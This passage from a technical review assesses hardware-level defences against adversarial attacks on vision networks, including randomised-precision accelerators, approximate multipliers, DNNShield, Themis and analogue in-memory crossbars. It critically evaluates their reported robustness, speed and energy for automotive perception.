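43 × 26 = (5 × 3) × 64 + (5 × 2 + 3 × 3) × 8 + (3 × 2) = 960 + 152 + 6 = 1,118

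The unit computes the four small products in parallel, which takes three cycles. Multiplying by 8 or 64 means shifting the bits left. A layer adds many such products, so the unit first adds all the partial results that need the same shift and then shifts the total once. For n products, this reduces the number of shifters that combine the small multipliers' results from 4n to 4. Shifting and adding take 39.7% of the new unit's area, compared with 67.0% in Bit Fusion.

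Above 8 bits, the whole unit runs four times, so a 16-bit multiplication takes 16 cycles and an 8-bit one takes four. The time per frame therefore varies with the randomly drawn precision. If arithmetic limits the speed, a detector that needs 15 milliseconds at 8 bits would need about 60 at 16 bits. A car's designers have to plan for the slowest frame, and the extra 45 milliseconds would use up most of the 54 that the Honda computer has to spare on average.

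### What random precision adds to adversarial training

Fu and colleagues always combined random precision with adversarial training, so their results show only what it adds. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was:

| Attack and bound | Adversarial training alone | With random precision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 51.2% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| PGD on the average of all precisions, 20 steps | 51.2% | 60.1% | 9.0 |
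| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 47.2% | 54.6% | 7.4 |
| Bandits, 8/255 | 59.8% | 71.8% | 12.0 |
| Bandits, 12/255 | 46.0% | 70.5% | 24.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 24.48 points comes from the last row, Bandits, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs over many queries. If the precision changes between queries, the outputs are inconsistent and the estimate gets worse, even if the model is no more robust. Raising the bound from 8/255 to 12/255 hardly helped the attacker against random precision, although it helped a lot against adversarial training alone. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, though the two bounds may involve separately trained models. The larger bound did help AutoAttack, with robust accuracy falling from 54.6% to 35.8%. Fu and colleagues report no signs of masking and cite the Bandits result as evidence against it.

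The second row is the paper's own adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the list of precisions and follows the gradient of the model's average output over all of them. This reduced the gain from 14.0 to 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 13.8 to 9.6 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. In the other white-box tests, the attacker picked a precision at random, as the chip does. Combining AutoAttack with averaging would be a harder test, and the gain might well fall below 7 points. On the road, the same sign appears in dozens of frames, and the chip processes each at a newly drawn precision, so a patch tuned to the average would have many chances to work.

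Part of the gain probably comes from the training. Compared with an adversarial training method called Free, random precision raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 42.9% under ten-step PGD at 4/255, and its accuracy on ordinary images from 60.2% to 64.6%. Random rounding during operation would hardly improve accuracy on ordinary images, so the new training method must have produced a better model. But on CIFAR-10, a larger network, WideResNet-32, lost almost four points of accuracy on ordinary images.

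The robustness comes from the algorithm rather than the new multiplier, which affects speed and energy, so another processor that supports the same precisions could run the method and get much the same protection. Even with random precision, the best accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 58.5%, well below the 75.28% of the strongest software-only model on the same images, although that model is more recent and may be much larger.

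### Faster than which chip?

Fu and colleagues simulated their accelerator in a 28-nanometre process and gave it the same area for memory and arithmetic as its two main competitors. Across six networks and four precisions, it compared with them as follows:

| Compared with | Throughput | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bit Fusion | 1.41 to 2.88 times | 1.91 to 7.58 times |
| Stripes | 1.15 to 4.59 times | 1.25 to 2.85 times |

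Both competitors are research designs for variable precision. These figures do not include the comparison a carmaker would want, between the chip and an ordinary 8-bit accelerator running an adversarially trained model.

Fu and colleagues also report 12.8 to 36.5 times DNNGuard's throughput per unit of area, depending on the network. DNNGuard has to run a detection network as well, so part of the difference comes from its extra work. The figures also assume precisions of 4 to 8 bits. With the default range of 4 to 16 bits, they fall to between 6.4 and 17.9 times. The draft of *2-in-1 Accelerator* recommends a wide range for robustness, because it lowers the chance that the attacker's precision matches the chip's.

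The chip can change its range of precisions at any time, and Fu and colleagues suggest using lower precisions in less dangerous surroundings to save energy. That would be difficult in a car, which cannot detect in advance which signs someone has altered.

### Multipliers that are wrong on purpose

Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues started from 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Multiplying the fractions takes 81% of a multiplier's power. It uses many full adders, small circuits that add two bits, A and B, and a carry from the previous position. The researchers replaced each full adder with a circuit that outputs B as the sum and A as the new carry. This circuit is right for four of the eight possible inputs. For example, if A is 1 and both B and the incoming carry are 0, it gives 2 instead of 1. The researchers left the sign and exponent exact because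 errors there could ruin the model's accuracy.

In 100 million random multiplications, the multiplier's result was too large in magnitude 96% of the time, and larger numbers generally produced larger errors. The average relative error was 33%. The same numbers always give the same error, but the numbers, and so the errors, differ from image to image. Guesmi and colleagues suggest that the multiplier exaggerates strong matches between an image and the features a network detects. This would make the network's output more confident and harder for an attacker to change.

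The multiplier replaced exact multiplication in two trained networks, which were not retrained. LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10 lost one point. Eight kinds of attack were tested, using adversarial examples that always fooled the exact networks. On the inexact hardware, their success rate was 1% to 28% against LeNet-5 and 12% to 38% against AlexNet. When the attacker queried the inexact LeNet-5 and trained a substitute network, the rate was at most 27%.

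The attackers in the first experiment did not know about the multiplier. The white-box tests gave them full access to it, but emulating it in software was so slow that a single adversarial example took five to six days. Guesmi and colleagues could therefore try only two attacks on a few digit images. Both attacks worked, but the mean squared change to the images had to be six times as large for one attack and three times as large for the other.

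### Accuracy that is too good

*Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, relied on a faster emulator to run more white-box tests. It used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a shorter fraction, and added VGG-11, a deeper network, on ImageNet. The protected networks still classified about 90% of test images correctly under PGD at a bound of 0.06 (about 15/255). Adversarially trained ImageNet models typically reach about half that accuracy at a much smaller bound.

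The study contains strong evidence of gradient masking. For many images the gradient was almost zero, so PGD had no direction to follow and barely changed the image. On CIFAR-10, single-step FGSM left accuracy at 80%, while 40-step PGD left it at 90%. The digit results are stronger evidence. The protected network kept 80% to 85% accuracy at a bound of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker with that bound can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly much more than one time in ten, so PGD must have missed successful attacks.

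Guesmi and colleagues concede that an adaptive attack is probably possible. The hardware's error never changes for a given input, so an attacker could build a smooth model of it and use that model's gradient. They suggest adding random noise to counter this. Samavatian and colleagues found that approximation with a fixed error rate is not enough to defend against high-confidence adversarial examples.

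Deeper networks also tolerate the multiplier less well. When it replaced every multiplication, clean accuracy fell by 14% for AlexNet and 26% for VGG-11. Keeping the first layer exact recovered most of the loss, so the researchers kept it exact in their security tests on both networks. *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) may help explain these losses. In that study, errors injected into ResNet models did the most damage when the errors consistently skewed results in one direction. In the worst cases, the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell from over 80% to below 10%.

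The energy savings look large against a 32-bit multiplier (simulated in a 45-nanometre process):

| Multiplier | Energy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 32-bit | 1 | 1 |
| Inexact, 32-bit | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Exact, bfloat16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Inexact, bfloat16 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Switching to exact bfloat16 saves more energy than making the 32-bit multiplier inexact. The figures also cover only the multiplier, while memory outside the processor accounts for 30% to 80% of an accelerator system's energy, according to Armeniakos and colleagues. They found that savings usually shrink at 8 bits, the typical precision in cars. For traffic sign classifiers at that precision, one set of approximate multipliers saved 15% to 22% of the energy and lowered accuracy by half a point.

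### Inexact multipliers at 8 bits

*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) tests six 8-bit multipliers in LeNet-5 and two deeper networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The multipliers come from two families, DRUM and scaleTRIM, which reduce computation by dropping less important bits. The attacks are FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative method.

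Robust accuracy in the deeper networks rose by 8 to 12 points in the best cases. The largest drop was 30 points, when ResNet-50 used a DRUM multiplier that keeps only three of the eight bits. That multiplier also reduced clean accuracy from 93.5% to 86.2%. Some multipliers raised robust accuracy at one attack strength and lowered it at another.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Askarizadeh and colleagues used only a subset of the test images, and the differences they report for LeNet-5 are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a sample of 64 images. The differences for the larger networks would fit samples of about 50, where a gain of 10 percentage points would be five images. The study gives little reason to expect that an approximate multiplier chosen to save energy will also make a model more robust.

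### Patches and other recent work

Most of these experiments used faint changes spread over a whole image. Patches seem much less sensitive to precision. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that patches transfer well between networks of different precision and keep a high attack success rate. A patch probably affects the model much more than differences in rounding do. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the model on patches while varying the number of bits, which again relies on adversarial training.

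*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) applies random precision to speech recognition, both to resist attacks and to detect them. Ordinary recordings give consistent results at different precisions, while manipulated ones tend not to. Current hardware can already switch precision. An adaptive attacker could still defeat the method, even when it is combined with other detection features, but only by adding audible noise. A similar limit would protect vehicles less, because an adversarial patch on the road is already visible and can pass for a sticker or graffiti. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) explores undervolting, which means running a graphics processor below its normal supply voltage, as another way to make a model more robust.

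## Prototypes built as circuits or on reconfigurable chips

Lowering a chip's supply voltage, or undervolting, causes errors that are hard to simulate because they depend on tiny manufacturing differences. The errors appear in different places on different chips but tend to recur in the same places on any one chip. Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, therefore undervolted an actual FPGA running a neural network, and also ran tests with a software model of the errors. They flagged an image whenever the normal and undervolted runs gave different labels. Across ten attacks, this caught an average of 77% of manipulated images on DenseNet and 90% on VGG16.

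Most prototypes serve to check the area, speed and power that a simulator assumes. The designer describes the circuit in a language such as Verilog. Synthesis software translates the description into logic gates, and layout software places the gates and routes the wires between them. The designer can then read off the area or, on an FPGA, the number of logic cells, memory blocks and multipliers used. The slowest path through the gates and wires sets the highest clock speed. Power depends on how often signals switch, and the software usually estimates it, so a power figure from a prototype is not always a measurement.

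Running the design on a board lets designers measure its real frame rate, which reflects delays from memory and from the processor that feeds the accelerator. A finished chip would run at a different speed, so the most useful comparison is with an unprotected version on the same board.

### DeepFense and its redundant checkers

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype in which several extra networks check each image while the main network classifies it. Most of these checkers are copies of the main network, retrained so that, in a chosen layer, the activations for each class cluster tightly around a centre. Each copy measures how far a new image's activations are from the centre of the predicted class, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

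The developer needs only genuine images to train the checkers and set this threshold. A security setting of 1% or 5% determines roughly what share of genuine images may fall outside the threshold. Each further checker trains on images altered to mislead the one before, so an attacker has to change an image more to mislead them all. Another kind of checker rebuilds the image from small pieces typical of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the result is poor.

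DeepFense combines the alarms into one probability that the image is adversarial:

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

The product covers only the k checkers that raised an alarm, and each Pₙ is the share of that checker's alarms that were correct in earlier tests. The system flags the image if P is at least 0.5. One checker with a Pₙ of 0.4 would not reach this threshold, but two such checkers together give P = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

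Rouhani and colleagues tested the design on handwritten digits with an attacker who knew about all the checkers:

| Checkers | Attacks stopped, 1% setting | False positives | Attacks stopped, 5% setting | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
| 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

At 30 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 27.6% would produce about eight false alarms a second. Sixteen checkers also require sixteen additional networks, each about the size of the main one, which is practical for digit recognition but hardly for a car's object detector.

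The FPGA had an advantage because it could run checkers in parallel. With small photographs of house numbers, a large FPGA ran eight checkers at 1,400 images a second, while the processor cores of a Jetson TX2, an embedded computer of the time, could run only one at that speed. The additional checkers raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.96. With one checker of each kind, a smaller FPGA processed on average 2.7 times as many images per joule as the TX2 with its graphics processor. The FPGA's power figure is an estimate from the synthesis software.

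### DNNShield drops weights at random

DNNShield needs no additional networks. It runs the main network again with some of the weights missing and measures how much the output changes. Samavatian and colleagues found that manipulated images usually react more strongly to this than genuine ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. The chip runs the complete network and records the class probabilities p.
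2. Software sets a maximum share of weights to drop. The more confident the prediction, the higher the maximum.
3. For each filter, a group of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output, the software draws a random share between zero and the maximum. It drops that share of the filter's weights, starting with the smallest.
4. The chip runs the reduced network and records the new probabilities q.
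5. A small circuit computes the distance D = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …, which lies between 0 and 2.
6. If D is very low, the image counts as genuine, and if D is very high, it counts as manipulated. Otherwise steps 3 to 5 start again with new random draws, and the chip uses the average distance. After a maximum of four or eight reduced passes, an undecided image counts as genuine.

Suppose that for one sign, the complete network outputs probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three classes, and the reduced network outputs 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The distance between the two outputs is 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.05 = 1.20, a large change.

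Dropping the smallest weights first is essential. When the researchers dropped weights at random, regardless of size, the detector flagged more than 90% of genuine images. Adjusting the drop rate to the network's confidence is just as important, because a fixed disturbance strong enough to expose high-confidence attacks would also change the output for many genuine images that are hard to classify. In a preliminary experiment that added errors to the activations instead, the detector flagged 80% of genuine images when the error rate was fixed high enough to catch most attacks.

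Samavatian and colleagues support this adjustment with a known result about classifiers under random noise. If the most likely class wins with probability P₁ and the runner-up has probability P₂, the prediction is stable within a distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R is about 2.3σ, and with 0.6 and 0.4 it is only about 0.25σ. However, this result applies to normally distributed noise added to the image, with P₁ and P₂ as the shares of noisy copies that receive each label. For dropped weights it is an analogy, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

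### How well DNNShield detects attacks

The researchers used 14 variants of two strong attack methods on ImageNet pictures. They report average detection rates of 86% for VGG16 and 88% for ResNet50, with a false-positive rate of 6% for both. Weighted equally, the 14 published results average about 90% and 94%, so the reported averages may weight the variants differently. Feature Squeezing detected 55% for VGG16 and 79% for ResNet50.

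The gap was widest for attacks that produced highly confident wrong predictions, which most of the rival hardware designs that Samavatian and colleagues re-tested also failed to detect. For one such attack variant on VGG16, DNNShield detected 93% of attacks and Feature Squeezing detected 4%. But for a variant designed to change as few pixels as possible, DNNShield detected only 67% on VGG16, while Feature Squeezing detected all of them.

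The adaptive test assumed an attacker who knows the defence and tries to make the altered image behave like a genuine one. The attacker picked a genuine image from another class and tried to match its output probabilities as well as cause the error. With a moderate emphasis on matching, every attack fooled the unprotected network, and DNNShield detected 95% of them on VGG16 and 84% on ResNet50. With a strong emphasis, only 58% of attempts on VGG16 and 31% on ResNet50 fooled the unprotected network, and DNNShield detected 81% and 39% of these, respectively. The changes to the images were then four to five times as large and clearly visible.

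This attack matches the output of the complete network, but detection depends on how the network behaves when weights are missing. An attack that averaged over many random draws would target the detector more directly. Samavatian and colleagues tried attacks that included the random noise, but none converged on a successful adversarial example. The defence may be robust to such attacks, or the attacks may have needed more averaging at each step.

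### What the additional passes cost

The DNNShield prototype ran on a Xilinx FPGA with 8-bit multiplications. On average, it took 1.53 times as long as the unprotected accelerator for ResNet50 and twice as long for VGG16, so a detector that needs 15 milliseconds would need roughly 8 to 15 milliseconds more. The time varies by image because more than 80% of genuine images need only one reduced pass, while an undecided image can need several.

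The accelerator saves time by skipping the missing weights. Software groups filters that have similar numbers of weights left, so the compute units working on them finish at about the same time. Small switches then supply each multiply-accumulate unit with the input for its next remaining weight. According to the paper, this reduces the overhead by 15% to 30% compared with a version that doesn't skip weights.

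A software version on a graphics processor took 15 to 25 times as long as the unprotected network. In *HASI*, an earlier account of the design, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) reported 14 to 20 times. Most of this delay came from a random number function that was apparently not optimised for the graphics processor, so better software might remove much of it. On an ordinary processor, the software version took 2.4 to 4.5 times as long as the unprotected network.

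The added circuitry is small:

| Resource | Unprotected | With DNNShield | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic cells (lookup tables) | 158,060 | 159,381 | 0.8% |
| Flip-flops (one-bit storage) | 112,501 | 113,630 | 1.0% |
| Memory blocks | 202.5 | 204 | 0.7% |
| Multiplier blocks | 696 | 696 | 0% |
| Total power | 6.29 W | 6.55 W | 4.1% |

The paper's headline figures of 2.65% for area and 5.1% for power are too high because they add up the percentages of separate resources. Power rises by 4%, but the chip draws this power for 1.53 to 2 times as long, so the energy per image rises by roughly 60% to 110%.

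### Themis removes patches from video

DNNShield's tests used digitally altered photographs. The prototype closest to road perception is Themis, which protects object detectors in video against adversarial patches. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. Its design starts from the observation that a patch produces unusually high activations in one small region of the network's first layer, while the highest activations in ordinary images are more scattered.

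In Themis, a search circuit marks every activation above 75% of the layer's maximum. It then slides a window across the layer and selects regions where marked activations fill more than 85% of the window. The accelerator blacks out each selected region in turn and runs the network again. If blacking out exactly one of the regions changes the result, Themis treats that region as the patch and uses the new result. This lets the system recover the hidden object as well as raise an alarm.

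Most of the image is the same in every run, so the accelerator recomputes only the blacked-out region and a margin around it. On average, this halves the time for the additional runs. In the first layer, for example, a region of 50 by 50 pixels requires recomputing 53 by 53 pixels. The margin grows from layer to layer, so deeper networks save less time. Themis also performs the full check on only one frame in ten. For the other nine, it estimates the patch's location from the motion in the video.

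Han and colleagues tested Themis on videos of people wearing T-shirts printed with an adversarial pattern. It raised the share of people the detector found from 4.4% to more than 93%, and average precision from 0.03 to 0.66. In an adaptive test on still images, the attacker designed patches with lower first-layer activations. Themis's detection rate fell to 82%, but the attack success rate also dropped, to 7.9%. The researchers did not test two patches in one scene, which might defeat the vote because blacking out one patch would leave the other in place.

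Han and colleagues also used different kinds of prototype to measure different things. They laid out the circuit for a 28-nanometre process to obtain its area and power, and found that the protection added about 1% to the hardware. Simulating the complete circuit for whole networks would have taken too long, so they used an architecture simulator to estimate timing. For the version that still runs the detector on every frame, they predicted that protection would increase running time by 16% to 25%. On an FPGA board, that version processed 22 frames a second, compared with 24 for the manufacturer's unprotected demonstration.

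That difference looks negligible, but most of it may come from the fully checked frames. If all of it does, each of those frames takes about 38 milliseconds longer, which uses most of the 54 milliseconds that the Honda computer has to spare on average. A patch that appears just after a full check could go unnoticed for up to nine frames. Still, Themis compares well with current software. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report runtimes for their patch defence on pedestrian images ranging from 0.33 seconds on a laptop to 1.38 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano. If those are times per image, the defence is far too slow to run on every frame of video from a moving car.

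### Running a hardened network cheaply

A developer can also rely on the network's design and training for robustness and use special hardware only to make it run faster. *NASGuard* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for networks designed by neural architecture search, in which software tries many structures and keeps the best. Searches that select for robustness tend to produce networks with many parallel branches. These run slowly on ordinary accelerators, which suit long sequences of large layers.

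NASGuard distributes a network's branches across the compute units, balances arithmetic against memory access and predicts which data to fetch next. The design, written in Verilog, was on average 1.74 times as fast as the baseline accelerator. It does not make any network more robust, so its value depends on whether networks found by architecture search are already more robust than others. *On Adversarial Robustness* found that without adversarial training, such networks were more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and simple tasks but less robust on larger datasets and harder tasks, which are closer to road perception.

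ARMOR, a more recent framework, starts with an adversarially trained network and removes parts of it. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, prune whole channels, each the output of one filter. Their software gives every channel a priority score:

priority = g / (S + ε)

Here g is the predicted hardware saving from removing the channel, for instance in clock cycles, and S is the channel's saliency, an estimate of how much the network's loss would change without it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A channel that saves 1,000 cycles and has a saliency of 0.10 scores about 10,000. One that saves only 400 cycles but has a saliency of 0.02 scores about 20,000, so the software removes it first.

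After each removal, the software attacks the network with 20-step PGD. It stops pruning once robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value. It then does some further adversarial training and converts the network to 8-bit numbers. Formulas based on the circuit predict the savings, and the latency predictions were within 2.5% of the figures from the FPGA design software. At the same latency, networks pruned with these predictions were almost always more robust than networks pruned by saliency alone.

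In one example, AlexNet shrank from 228 to 12.5 megabytes and needed about a third of the original multiply-accumulate operations. Robust accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.1%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The paper's headline gains are up to 68 times lower latency and 170 times better energy efficiency than a server processor, and up to 6.4 and 33 times for a graphics processor. These figures compare the compressed network on the FPGA with the original on the other hardware. The gains are much smaller when all three run the same compressed network:

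| FPGA compared with | Latency gain, original network | Latency gain, same compressed network | Energy gain, same compressed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server processor | 11 to 68 times | 4 to 10 times | 12 to 30 times |
| Graphics processor | 3.3 to 6.4 times | 0.97 to 2.4 times | 2.1 to 5.3 times |

The graphics processor was a large workstation model that processed one small image at a time, so much of it was probably idle. Pruning also did little to speed it up, because its software libraries handle irregular channel counts inefficiently. The FPGA version can have a separate processing unit for each channel that remains after pruning.

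### From radar targets to road scenes

ARMOR classifies radar images of targets, not road scenes. Each image is a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale picture of one ground vehicle or ship, which the network assigns to one of ten or five classes. The tests included no adversarial patches, and the network did not have to find objects in a larger scene. Its latencies of well under a millisecond are therefore weak evidence of how fast a car's object detector would run.

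The pruning method could carry over to cars, since it works on any convolutional network for which a designer can predict the hardware savings. But a car's accelerator has a fixed number of compute units and can't be rebuilt for each network. The closest test to those conditions is a version of ARMOR on a smaller FPGA, where eight processing units handle one layer after another. Pruning for speed reduced AlexNet's latency from 2.55 to 0.49 milliseconds and its robust accuracy from 74.7% to 71.6%. Another network's latency fell from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds, and its robust accuracy fell by five percentage points.

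On such a chip, a layer with C channels needs C/8 rounds of computation, rounded up, so pruning saves a round only when the channel count falls to the next multiple of eight. A layer cut from 64 channels still needs eight rounds at 57 and drops to seven only at 56. The next layer does benefit at once, because it has fewer inputs to process. A detector for street scenes may have fewer channels to spare than a network that distinguishes ten vehicles, so Wickramasinghe and colleagues' results don't show how far a developer could prune such a detector before robustness suffers.

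## Experiments on processors whose arithmetic is physically noisy

Digital accelerators running at their normal voltage return the same numbers whenever they process the same image with the same weights, so a design like DNNShield has to generate its randomness separately. Analogue processors compute with physical quantities such as electric current or light, and their results vary slightly from run to run without any added circuit. In 2020, two groups simulated analogue processors and predicted that the processors' errors would make attacks less effective. IBM researchers tested this prediction on a physical chip in 2024.

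### Multiplying and adding with currents

Analogue in-memory computing performs multiply-accumulate operations inside the memory that holds the weights. This memory is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a programmable resistor (often called a memristor) at every crossing. Each resistor's conductance, the current it lets through per volt, represents one weight.

The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor equals voltage times conductance, which gives the product. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that meet in a wire add up, which gives the sum. The current at the bottom of column j is therefore

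Iⱼ = V₁G₁ⱼ + V₂G₂ⱼ + … + VₙGₙⱼ

All columns of the crossbar work at the same time, and the weights stay in the memory. According to Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, an analogue multiply-accumulate operation uses orders of magnitude less energy than a digital one. Converters at the edges of the crossbar turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents back into digital numbers.

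Take a crossbar with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (microamperes per volt):

| | Column 1 ("stop") | Column 2 ("yield") |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 0.2 V | 50 | 20 |
| Row 2, 0.1 V | 30 | 80 |

Column 1 carries 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 13 microamperes and column 2 carries 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 12 microamperes, so the network outputs "stop".

Three kinds of noise disturb this result. Programming noise arises because the chip cannot set a conductance exactly when it writes the weights. If the four values come out as 47, 22, 29 and 83, the columns carry 12.3 and 12.7 microamperes, and the answer changes to "yield". This error stays until someone rewrites the memory.

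Read noise is a fluctuation in the conductances while the chip is computing. If the 47 becomes 48 during one reading, column 1 carries 12.5 microamperes. Output noise comes mainly from the amplifiers and other circuits at the end of each column. If it adds 0.4 to column 1 and subtracts 0.1 from column 2, the totals are 12.9 and 12.6, and the answer is "stop" again, though the next reading may differ.

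The effect of an error in a weight depends on the input. A conductance that is 3 microsiemens too low reduces the current by 0.6 microamperes at 0.2 V and has no effect at 0 V. Output noise has the same strength for every input.

Crossbars also distort results in a fixed way, because the resistance of their wires and driver circuits uses up part of the voltage. Larger crossbars and more conductive devices increase this distortion.

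### What the crossbar simulations predicted

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated three crossbars whose currents fell short of the ideal by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. They used ordinary image classifiers without adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy under 30-step PGD for a digital processor and for the most distorted crossbar:

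| Images and bound | Digital | Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | Crossbar, attacker uses the same model of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4% | 10.3% | 0.8% |

The informed attacker ran each image forward through the simulated crossbar, then computed the gradient on the backward pass as if the arithmetic were exact. This removed most of the crossbar's benefit. Even against the unaware attacker, accuracy was only 17.2% at a perturbation bound of 2/255, while the strongest adversarially trained software model on these images keeps about 75% at 8/255.

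Black-box attackers did even better when they could query the crossbar and train substitute networks on its outputs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.3% at 4/255, compared with 18.9% for the digital network under the corresponding attack. Against the unaware white-box attacker, the crossbar gave about as much protection as rounding the input image to 4 bits in software, which left the digital network with 55.3% accuracy at 1/255.

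Differences between chips may help the defender, because an attacker who prepares for the wrong chip can do worse than one who ignores the hardware. An attack prepared on the most distorted crossbar left 43.5% accuracy on the least distorted one, compared with 17.6% for an attack that ignored the hardware.

The second simulation added random variation of 10% to the conductances. Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, report that crossbars improved robustness by more than 10 to 20 points. They measured this by adversarial loss, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. For one network on CIFAR-10 with an attack bound of 8/255, the loss was 84.0 points in software and 67.4 on a large crossbar.

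Adversarial loss, the drop from clean to adversarial accuracy, can shrink without any gain in protection. If a crossbar lowers clean accuracy from 85% to 70% and every attack still succeeds, adversarial loss falls from 85 to 70 points. Clean accuracy fell on the simulated crossbars, so part of the reported gain may reflect lower accuracy on ordinary images. PGD attacks computed on the crossbar also reduced accuracy less than attacks transferred from the software network, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the protection to disturbed gradients.

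A carmaker would probably want to combine a noisy chip with adversarial training. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, found that the two work poorly together. When moved to simulated crossbars, adversarially trained networks lost on average twice as much accuracy on ordinary images as conventionally trained ones. Under white-box PGD attacks made without knowledge of the crossbar, the crossbar raised the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but only when the attacker changed the image by more than the bound used in training.

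### DetectX adds up the currents

Unusual column currents might also reveal an attack. Moitra and Panda (2021), in *DetectX*, add up the magnitudes of all column currents in the network's first layer:

S = |I₁| + |I₂| + … + |Iₘ|

In the two-column example, S is 13 + 12 = 25 microamperes. Attacked images tend to give a slightly higher sum, but the difference is too small to use in an ordinary network. Moitra and Panda therefore train the first layer to produce a low sum for clean images and a high one for strongly attacked images. They then freeze that layer and train the rest of the network on clean and weakly attacked images, which restores some of the lost accuracy.

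A small digital circuit computes the sum S and looks up how often images with that sum were clean in earlier tests. If 90% of those images were clean, the circuit accepts the new image with a probability of 90%, so it rejects one in ten clean images with that sum. The circuit uses about 2.7 nanojoules for one CIFAR-10 image, a tenth or less of what two neural-network detectors need.

The retraining lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the system accepted and correctly classified 80.1% of clean images, while the unprotected network correctly classified 87%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 42.2% and 53.5%. The system detected strong attacks almost perfectly, but for the weakest PGD attack on Tiny ImageNet, the AUC was only 0.65, and the system accepted and misclassified 59% of attacked images.

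All these results come from simulation, and the main tests assumed crossbars with no variation between devices. When Moitra and Panda included realistic variation, detection got worse. DetectX also reacted to patches of random noise, which Moitra and Panda count as a success. In a car, a grainy night-time image might trigger it too.

Moitra and Panda call DetectX immune to attackers who target the detector, because it contains no neural network. Their white-box attacks aimed only to cause a wrong classification, however. The sum S has a usable gradient, so an attacker could maximise

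L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · S(x + δ)

where c sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the current low. Without a test of this kind, the claim of immunity has little support.

### IBM's test on a phase-change chip

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first such test on an analogue in-memory chip. IBM built the chip in a 14-nanometre process. It stores weights in phase-change memory, whose material conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous, with usable states in between. Its 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 cells can hold about 4.2 million weights. Each cell contains four devices, two for the positive part of a weight and two for the negative part.

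The researchers trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and then retrained it with random noise on the weights, so that it would tolerate the chip's errors. In 2020, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, had shown that training designed for such noise lets a network move to this kind of memory without appreciable loss of accuracy. Lammie and colleagues compared five platforms:

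| Platform | Physical or modelled | Clean accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 32-bit | Software | 88.42% | – |
| Network retrained with noise, 32-bit | Software | 87.80% | 0.62 |
| Digital accelerator, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | Modelled | 86.56% | 1.86 |
| Analogue chip | Modelled from measurements | 84.85% | 3.57 |
| Analogue chip | Physical | 84.31% | 4.11 |

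On the physical chip, the crossbars did the multiplications and additions, and software handled the remaining operations in floating point.

The team used PGD and two attacks that work without gradients. Square randomly searches for changes to square regions of the image, and OnePixel changes only a few pixels. For each attack, they increased the number of steps and the size of the change together and plotted the success rate.

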